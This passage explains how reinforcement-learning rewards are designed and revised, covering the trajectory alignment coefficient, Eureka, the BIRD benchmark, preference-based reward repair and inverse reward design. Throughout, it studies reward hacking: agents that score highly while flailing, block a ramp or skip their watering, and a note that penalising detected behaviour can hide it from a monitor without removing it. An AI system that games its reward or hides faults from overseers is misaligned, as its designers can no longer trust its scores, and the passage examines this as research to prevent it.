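4. Count how often the returns put a pair in the same order as the person did.

The formula is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

coefficient = (*P* − *Q*) / √((*P* + *Q* + *X*)(*P* + *Q* + *Y*))

*P* is the number of pairs in the same order and *Q* the number in the opposite order. *X* is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and *Y* the number tied only in the person's judgement. The result ranges from −1 to 1. Without ties, it is (*P* − *Q*) / (*P* + *Q*).

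In the paper's example, a car can drive safely (10 points), stay parked (0) or crash (−50). A gamble with a 90% chance of a safe drive and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rather stay parked. The reward orders the other five pairs correctly, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

For the vehicle, suppose the designer ranks braking above swerving and swerving above keeping speed, and ranks the passage above the detour. That gives four pairs:

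| Reward | Obstacle pairs in the right order | Passage pair | Coefficient | Where the best policy is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision cost 100 | 0 of 3 | Right | −0.5 | Passage |
| Collision cost 180 | 0 of 3 | Wrong | −1 | Nowhere |
| Collision cost 250 | 3 of 3 | Wrong | 0.5 | Obstacle |
| Cost 100, and 3 points off for not braking near the obstacle | 2 of 3 | Right | 0.5 | Both |

No collision penalty on its own can raise the coefficient to 1, so the designer can tell before any training that the reward lacks a term. But the last two rewards have the same coefficient, even though only one of them produces the right behaviour in both places. This is because the coefficient counts every pair of options equally, while an optimal policy depends only on which option ranks first. Muslimani and colleagues chose to count pairs equally because the ranking of middling behaviour matters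 for an agent that has to perform while it is still learning.

Potential-based shaping and multiplication by a positive number also provably leave the coefficient unchanged, as long as the trajectories in each pair have the same distribution of starting states. The proof is for tasks without an end. This invariance prevents false alarms about harmless changes. It also means the coefficient cannot detect a reward whose numbers are too large for a particular algorithm, so it offers no protection against that form of overfitting.

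In a user study, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. Each participant saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and worked under three conditions:

| What participants saw | Share of choices that picked the better reward |
|---|---|
| The rewards only | 65% |
| The rewards and their coefficients | 93% |
| The rewards, their coefficients and a plot of the rankings | 95% |

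Both improvements were statistically significant. However, the "expert" ranking came from the number of steps without hunger, which the researchers also used to decide which reward was better. The study therefore tested whether the coefficient helps people use a correct ranking, but a real expert's ranking may contain mistakes.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave practitioners the harder job of setting all eight weights of a Lunar Lander reward. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips. Eleven participants adjusted the weights and saw the resulting returns for each pair after every change. Six of them also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward and measured how often the agents landed on the pad.

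Agents landed on the pad in 63% of runs for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it (*p* = 0.04, one-sided test). The group with the coefficient also reported a 30% lower mental workload. Both groups were small, and results varied widely within them. Of the five people without the coefficient, four produced rewards that never led to a landing on the pad, while the fifth had a landing rate of 99%. Of the six with it, three had landing rates of 99% or more, and the others had rates of 60%, 17% and 0%. The task's standard reward led to a landing on the pad in 100% of runs.

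The coefficient predicts success only loosely. One reward with a coefficient of 0.68 never led to a landing on the pad, while another with 0.62 led to one every time. The reward that reached only 17% had a coefficient of 0.73. It gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else, so it put most pairs of clips in the right order but left an untrained policy with almost nothing to learn from.

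Participants with the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average. Repeatedly adjusting weights against a fixed set of comparisons can overfit the reward to that set, particularly if its trajectories are similar. The 2025 paper recommends including trajectories with clearly different behaviour, because a set drawn from one region of the task may miss faults elsewhere.

### Holding out scenes and learners

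Machine-learning researchers normally test a model on data they did not use to build it. A reward designer can do the same with scenes and learners:

1. Before tuning, set aside some scenes, including ones that call for a different trade-off, such as the narrow passage.
2. Tune the reward on the remaining scenes.
3. Train new policies on the finished reward with another algorithm, a larger network and a longer run.
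4. Test them in the scenes set aside, and count outcomes such as crashes and completed trips instead of adding up the reward.

In their 2025 study, Muslimani and colleagues followed part of this practice when deciding which rewards were better. They averaged results over three algorithms, each with 18 combinations of settings and ten random seeds, so that no reward would come out ahead just because it happened to suit one learner. All three algorithms were closely related to Q-learning, though, so the test gives little evidence about neural networks.

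A new algorithm may fail because it learned badly, so the designer should compare the returns of the actual and desired behaviour before blaming the reward.

Scenes also become less useful for testing with repeated use. Suppose a bad reward has a 5% chance of passing the final test by luck. If a designer tries 20 such rewards and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Once a scene has influenced a revision, it belongs with the tuning scenes, and the designer needs a new one for the final test.

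Even a fresh test can miss rare harms. The original vehicle crashes in 2% of its encounters with an obstacle, so it has a 13% chance of completing 100 encounters without a crash. A designer who counts only crashes could then approve it, although checking its speed near obstacles would reveal the problem immediately. Designers also can't set aside a test scene they haven't thought of, such as the lava, or test a reward on a more capable learner that doesn't exist yet.

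## Whether repeated reward revision converges on good behaviour

A penalty of 3 points for keeping speed near an obstacle makes the vehicle swerve. Suppose its designer doesn't want that either and takes 3 points off swerving. Swerving then earns 4.5 points instead of 7.5, so the vehicle brakes, which earns 6. Two revisions were enough here, but this example doesn't show that a designer who keeps removing bad behaviour will always end up with good behaviour.

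### Three meanings of convergence

People can mean different things when they say that this process converges:

- The reward stops changing.
- The reviewer stops objecting.
- The behaviour meets the intended objective, including in situations that nobody has reviewed.

The vehicle's reward has stopped changing and its reviewer is satisfied, but the test road doesn't include the narrow passage, so the reviewer hasn't seen how the vehicle behaves there. If the passage's walls count as obstacles, the same penalty makes the vehicle take the detour, against the designer's wishes.

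A reward can stop changing while the reviewer still has objections, for example because the project has run out of time. It may also never settle. A designer who adjusts only the collision penalty could alternate forever between raising it to make the vehicle brake and lowering it to make the vehicle use the passage, because no single value of the penalty produces both behaviours.

### An argument that revision ends

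Under strong assumptions, revision does end. The following argument is not taken from a published paper. Call an action in a particular state a pair, and call the pair bad if the designer would reject that action in that state. Assume that:

1. There are finitely many pairs.
2. Training always finds a policy with the highest possible return under the current reward, and this policy takes one definite action in each state.
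3. If the policy ever uses a bad pair, the reviewer finds one.
4. The designer penalises that pair heavily enough that no optimal policy uses it again.
5. Some acceptable policy exists, and the designer never penalises a pair that it uses.

Every revision penalises a pair that the current policy uses. Later policies avoid all the penalised pairs, so the designer never penalises the same pair twice. There are finitely many pairs, so the revisions must stop. When they do, the policy uses no bad pair, because otherwise the reviewer would have found one.

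The fourth assumption can hold only because the fifth does. The acceptable policy never incurs a penalty, so its return stays the same, and a large enough penalty gives every policy that uses the bad pair a lower return. Let *D* be the current best policy's return minus the acceptable policy's, and let *p* be the smallest average discounted number of uses per episode among policies that use the bad pair. Any penalty above *D*/*p* is then large enough. Near the obstacle, keeping speed earns 2 points more than braking and happens once per encounter, so the penalty must exceed 2. If a policy used a bad pair in only one episode out of 100, the penalty would have to be 100 times as large to offset the same difference.

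The argument also limits the number of revisions. If there are three possible actions near the obstacle and only braking is acceptable, the designer needs at most two revisions.

A suitable reward always exists in this setting. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that every policy that takes one definite action in each state is optimal under some reward. For example, the reward could be 0 for each action the policy takes and −1 for every other action. But a designer who could write that reward would already know the right action in every state and would hardly need to train an agent.

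### Corrections that carry over to new tasks

A penalty on one state-action pair teaches the agent nothing about states it has never visited. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) prove a limit on the number of corrections when they do carry over. In their setting, a person has fixed general preferences that the agent doesn't know, such as courtesy to other drivers. The agent faces a series of tasks, each with its own known reward, such as one for parking. Whenever the agent's policy falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance ε, the person demonstrates the best policy.

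The preferences are weights on *d* features, and the agent narrows them down as follows:

1. Keep a region of weights that could be the true ones, and act as if the centre of the region were correct.
2. After a demonstration, discard the half of the region in which the demonstrated policy would score lower than the agent's own.
3. Draw the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around the remaining half, and use it as the new region.

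With six features, each demonstration shrinks the region's volume by at least 7%. The total number of corrections grows no faster than *d*² log(*d*/ε), regardless of which tasks come up or how many.

This is much closer to good behaviour in new situations, but it requires a complete list of features. If none of them reflects whether the vehicle frightens bystanders, no choice of weights can penalise it for doing so. The person also has to notice every significant shortfall and know the best policy. Amin and colleagues say that a shortfall the person doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. That is reasonable for counting corrections, but it treats behaviour as good whenever the reviewer is satisfied.

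### Too many pairs and imperfect training

A real vehicle has continuous speeds and distances, so the number of state-action pairs is infinite, and each new penalty may just move the fast driving slightly further from the obstacle. Rounding the speeds and distances makes the number of pairs finite but large. With 100 distances, 40 speeds and three actions, there are 12,000 pairs. The acceptable policy might use 4,000 of them, which leaves up to 8,000 revisions. At an hour of training each, they would take about 11 months.

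A surrogate tree can shorten this considerably, because one branch may cover hundreds of pairs that the designer can penalise at once. But the branch may also include a pair that the acceptable policy needs, as happened with the passage.

Finding the smallest sufficient penalties is difficult even with a perfect model of the environment. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) looks for the smallest change to a reward that makes an optimal agent avoid forbidden actions while still performing well under the original reward. The paper proves that finding the best solution is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Designers can use larger penalties than necessary, but this may slow learning.

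Training also rarely finds an optimal policy, so the vehicle may keep using a bad pair even when its penalty is already large enough, and the designer may raise the penalty again unnecessarily. A poorly trained policy can also pass a review that a better-trained one would fail. For example, the cars stopped on the ramp only once their network was large enough.

For this reason, Skalse and Abate want a reward to rank all policies correctly, including mediocre ones. They prove that when a task has several objectives, a single reward can do this only if the correct ranking orders policies by a weighted sum of those objectives. Except in trivial cases, no single reward correctly ranks policies for the goal of first reaching an acceptable level of safety and then going as fast as possible, even if it makes the right policy optimal. Repeated revision could therefore settle on a reward that produces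 good behaviour if training finds the optimal policy, but bad behaviour if ordinary training falls short of it.

### A reviewer who misses things

Revision stops as soon as the reviewer overlooks a fault. Suppose a policy needs 20 corrections in a row, and the reviewer has a 90% chance of noticing the fault in each round. If the rounds are independent, the chance of getting through all 20 is 12%. In the other 88% of cases, the reviewer approves a policy that still has a fault.

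Search tools such as a surrogate tree should make the reviewer more likely to find faults. But they also determine which faults the reviewer can see, and penalising behaviour that a monitor detects can hide the behaviour instead of removing it.

### Faults that exist only in sequences

A sequence of actions can be bad even when each action is acceptable. For example, one lane change is fine, but three in five seconds may not be. A reviewer who judges one state-action pair at a time would miss this problem, and penalising all lane changes could stop the vehicle from overtaking. ITERS dealt with this by letting users mark whole stretches of behaviour.

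Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that some tasks have no suitable reward of the usual kind, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Take a vehicle that passes two obstacles on every trip, each on the left or the right. The designer accepts left both times or right both times, but not weaving from one side to the other. Suppose a reward gave both acceptable policies the highest possible return, *M*:

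left at the first + left at the second = *M*

right at the first + right at the second = *M*

Adding these gives 2*M* for the four rewards. The two weaving policies use the same four rewards in different combinations, so their returns also add up to 2*M*. Neither can exceed *M*, so both must equal *M*, and weaving gets the same return as steady driving. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) describes the reverse case, in which the acceptable policies are the two that take different actions in the two states.

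This is less serious for a designer than it sounds, because one acceptable policy is usually enough. For example, a small extra reward for passing on the left makes "always left" the best policy. It is harder if the designer wants the vehicle to choose whichever side suits the trip and then stick to it.

The state then needs to include the side the vehicle last chose. This turns "pass on the right after passing on the left" into an ordinary bad state-action pair that the designer can penalise. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) likewise notes that adding to the state can resolve a counterexample of this sort. But each addition increases the number of states. Recognising a third lane change within five steps requires recording whether the vehicle changed lanes in each of the previous four, which multiplies the number of states by 16.

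Abel and colleagues also give efficient algorithms that construct a reward for a task or determine that none exists. A designer with a complete model of a small environment could use one of these algorithms to check whether revision can succeed before starting it.

### A vehicle that stays parked

The argument above guarantees only that the final policy avoids bad pairs. A vehicle that stays parked never reaches its destination, but it uses no bad pair if the reviewer accepts that vehicles sometimes have to wait. The final policy may therefore leave the vehicle parked if idling earns more reward than the acceptable policy.

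The original reward may already favour idling. In the ITERS grid, walking four steps to the goal scores −3. If the agent could wait, penalising its spinning would just teach it to stand still, which scores 0.

Penalties on outcomes can also create the problem. Suppose a trip earns 6 points of progress and even careful driving has a 1% chance of a crash. Once the designer raises the collision penalty above 600, the vehicle's expected reward is higher if it never sets off. Such a penalty breaks the fifth assumption because it also falls on acceptable driving.

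A reviewer can catch this by also checking how many trips the vehicle completes. "Wait on a clear road" would be an anomalous branch in the vehicle's tree, if the tree has a feature for how clear the road is.

### Eureka

Many published systems for revising rewards replace the designer with a language model and the reviewer with a numerical score. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, describe a well-known one:

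1. Give the language model GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's code, without any existing reward.
2. Have it write 16 reward functions, each with its terms listed separately.
3. Train a policy on each reward, and score the policy with a fixed measure of the task, such as the share of successful attempts.
4. Keep the reward whose policy scored highest, and record how the value of each term changed during training.
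5. Give GPT-4 this reward and the record, and ask for 16 improved versions.
6. Stop after five rounds, and return the best reward found in any of them.

The record in step 4, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection, is a simple explanation of training. If it shows that one reward term hardly changed, for instance, GPT-4 might rescale or replace that term. When GPT-4 received only the task score, without the record, the average result on one set of tasks fell by 28.6%.

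Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52% across all 29. Two rounds of 16 rewards also did better than a single round of 32, so the feedback helped even when the number of attempts was the same.

Eureka returns the best reward it has found, so its best recorded score never falls from one round to the next. This guarantees a kind of convergence on the score, but not on good behaviour. Ma and colleagues tested the difference by training a simulated humanoid to run. In one version, a person watched the policies and described in words what to change. Twenty people then compared videos of the resulting policy with videos of the one Eureka had produced from the score alone. A large majority preferred the human-guided policy. It ran a little slower, but its gait was safer and more stable, which the score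 did not measure.

### A benchmark for iterative reward design

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces a benchmark called BIRD that runs competing systems under the same conditions. It compares six methods:

| Method | How it revises rewards |
|---|---|
| Eureka | Revises the best reward so far |
| REvolve | Keeps several separate groups of rewards, and changes or combines their members |
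| RF-Agent | Treats past rewards as a tree, and expands the promising branches |
| R* | Adds to Eureka by swapping terms between rewards and refitting their numbers |
| CARD | Revises one reward at a time, and can check that it scores successful runs above failed ones |
| RDA | Works like Eureka, but a model that looks at images of the behaviour provides the score |

The tests covered 21 simulated robot tasks, including opening drawers, helping patients and walking. Each method except CARD tried eight rewards in each of five rounds, training 40 policies per search. CARD trained four policies per search and ran on only 15 tasks. The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards.

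REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks and came second to RDA on the humanoid tasks. None of the other methods was consistently better than the rest.

The researchers also switched 30 individual design choices on and off, using nine tasks and three of the methods. Only four clearly helped:

- testing the version of the policy that earned the most under its own reward during training, instead of the last version
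- giving the language model a summary of the results
- using task success as the score
- showing the language model the last four turns of its work

With so many comparisons, about one choice could look helpful by chance. The other 26 may still help in some settings, since the results varied a lot between tasks. The researchers then tried 24 combinations of choices on four tasks, starting from RDA. Most did not clearly improve on RDA, but the researchers used the best one to build two new methods. These ranked first and second overall, even without the tasks used for tuning.

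Additional rounds brought diminishing returns. The researchers suggest this is because later revisions mostly adjust the weights of existing terms and rarely change the reward's structure. In a separate test, they gave Eureka a budget of 16 rewards and varied how many rounds it could spread them over. The number of rounds made little difference on seven of ten tasks. On three harder tasks, a single round of 16 did worst, so feedback still helped where the first attempts had failed.

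By another measure, the rewards did not move towards the benchmark's official reward. The researchers used a distance that is 0 when two rewards favour the same policies and about 0.7 when they are unrelated. On ten manipulation tasks, the rewards of four methods started roughly 0.2 to 0.3 from the official reward. Over five rounds, the distance fell significantly in only 1 of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in 10. Policies improved anyway, and a smaller distance did not go with a higher score. A different reward can teach the same behaviour, so this isn't necessarily a fault, but designers can't take better scores as a sign that the reward is approaching a correct formula.

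### High scores for strange movements

The researchers' small rating study also tested whether high scores meant good behaviour. The two raters judged 257 video clips for completion and, on most tasks, for naturalness. Of the 67 clips that showed a humanoid robot trying to walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the reward that counts as success, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The robots typically flailed their limbs.

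The researchers also wrote two simple programs by hand, one that made the robot hop while facing backwards and one that made it rock in place. Both earned about as much reward as the nine policies. The official rewards therefore favour the strange movements, so these movements can't just be an accident of training.

The study's two raters knew its purpose, so their ratings are weak evidence of what people in general would accept. Of the 73 naturalness ratings for walking and crawling, 70 were the lowest possible, so the high-scoring policies were not the only ones that looked strange. The study therefore shows only that a policy can score well without moving as people expect, not that optimizing for the score made the movements worse. Across all the tasks, 11 of the 75 clips rated high for completion were rated low for naturalness.

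Claude Opus 5 also rated the clips. On poor policies, its ratings were about as close to the benchmark score as the human ratings were. On the best policies, its average error rose to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the human error stayed near 0.23. A search that relies on such a judge therefore loses reliable feedback once the policies become good. The model also rated some clips in which the camera angle hid the result, and the researchers discovered this only when people watched the videos.

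### Repairing a reward from preferences

A person who can't say which term is wrong may still be able to say which of two runs is better. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use such comparisons to correct a written reward. Their method, preference-based reward repair, also needs a reference policy, which can be a simple or mediocre one:

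1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run this policy and the reference policy, and ask a person to choose between pairs of runs, one from each.
3. Train a network to output a correction for each step, so that the written reward plus the correction agrees with the person's choices.
4. Return to step 1 with the corrected reward.

Many corrections would fit the same choices, so the training in step 3 favours small ones. If the written reward already ranked a pair of runs correctly, the method keeps the correction for both close to zero. Otherwise, it keeps only the preferred run's correction close to zero, so most of the change is a penalty on the rejected run. For the vehicle, the correction would tend to lower the reward for keeping speed near the obstacle and leave the reward for braking unchanged. The method relaxes both preferences over time, in case the fault is a reward that is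 too low.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove two results about this process. One limits regret, the total true return lost over all rounds by using the chosen policies instead of the best policy. After *T* rounds, regret grows no faster than a constant times √*T*, ignoring logarithmic factors. The limit on average regret per round therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, so halving it takes about four times as many rounds.

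The proof assumes that the true return is a weighted sum of known features of a run. It also assumes that the person prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(*G*₁ − *G*₂))

where *G*₁ and *G*₂ are the true returns. With a difference of 2 points, the person picks the better run 88% of the time. The constant in the limit can be enormous. One of its factors is the reciprocal of this curve's smallest slope, and if the curve has to cover differences of up to 10 points, that factor is about 22,000. The guarantee also applies only to a version that sometimes compares other policies, chosen because the data so far say least about them. The researchers didn't test that version, because choosing those policies is impractical in large tasks.

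Their other result does apply to the general approach they tested. If the policy doesn't change from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The person has already compared the two, so if the reference policy were better, the corrected reward would reflect that and training would have moved away from the current policy.

Under the theorem, a policy that has stopped changing behaves at least as well as the reference policy. This is a low standard if the reference policy is poor, and the theorem does not guarantee that the policy will stop changing. The theorem also requires error-free choices and enough comparisons to cover everything either policy might do.

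The experiments used four tasks with known flaws in their rewards, three of them from the study by Pan and colleagues:

| Task | Flaw in the written reward | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Highway traffic | Pays for average speed | Cars block the ramp |
| Pandemic rules | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns continue when infections are low |
| Insulin dosing | Puts too much weight on the cost of treatment | The patient's health suffers |
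| Watering tomatoes in a grid | Counts tomatoes as watered when the agent stands at the sprinkler | The agent never waters them all |

With enough comparisons, the method did at least as well as every alternative on all four tasks, and its policies outperformed the reference policies. After two corrections, it was already well ahead on every task except traffic, where it tied with learning a reward from scratch.

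The alternatives' performance often fluctuated or declined as they received more comparisons, because a small change in a reward can cause a large change in the best policy. The repair method was much more stable on three of the tasks, partly because it keeps corrections small.

A program made all the comparisons by applying the true reward with some random error, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with real people. The results are averages over three training runs. When the researchers trained new policies on the finished rewards for longer, the traffic and pandemic policies stayed as good or improved, but the insulin policy eventually got worse, even though revision had stopped changing its reward.

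### Treating the final reward as evidence

A reward that has survived many revisions has proved itself only in the scenes where people checked it. Inverse reward design, the method by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that the lava example comes from, builds this limit into the agent. The agent asks which true rewards would have led a sensible designer to write this one for those scenes. The method assumes that

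P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return in the training scenes)

The true return here is the return, under the true reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose the vehicle's designer tuned the reward only on the obstacle road and ended with a collision cost of 250. At least two true rewards would explain this choice, because both make braking the best action there:

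| Possible true reward | Passage | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Collision cost of 250 | 6.9 | 8 |
| Collision cost of 100, and 3 points off for not braking near obstacles in the open | 8.75 | 8 |

A vehicle that takes its reward literally treats the detour as definitely better. With inverse reward design, it would account for the possibility that its designer wants it to use the passage.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine this uncertainty with cautious planning, in which the agent chooses the path with the best result under the least favourable plausible reward. They tested this approach in grid worlds where the training map had only dirt, grass and a target, but 5% of the test map was lava. Agents that took the written reward literally often drove through the lava, while those that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it.

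In a harder version, the agents had no label for lava and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. The method still helped, but it worked less well when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier could label lava as the target, and the agents couldn't easily recover the information the classifier had discarded.

One drawback of caution is that the agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. In the table, the passage could be worth as little as 6.9 and the detour is always worth 8, so a cautious vehicle takes the detour even if its designer wants it to use the passage. The method also requires the true reward to be among its candidates, and the tests included only rewards that are weighted sums of features.

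Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that agents will need to ask their designers follow-up questions. Here the vehicle could ask whether to use the passage, and a yes from the designer would rule out a collision penalty of 250.
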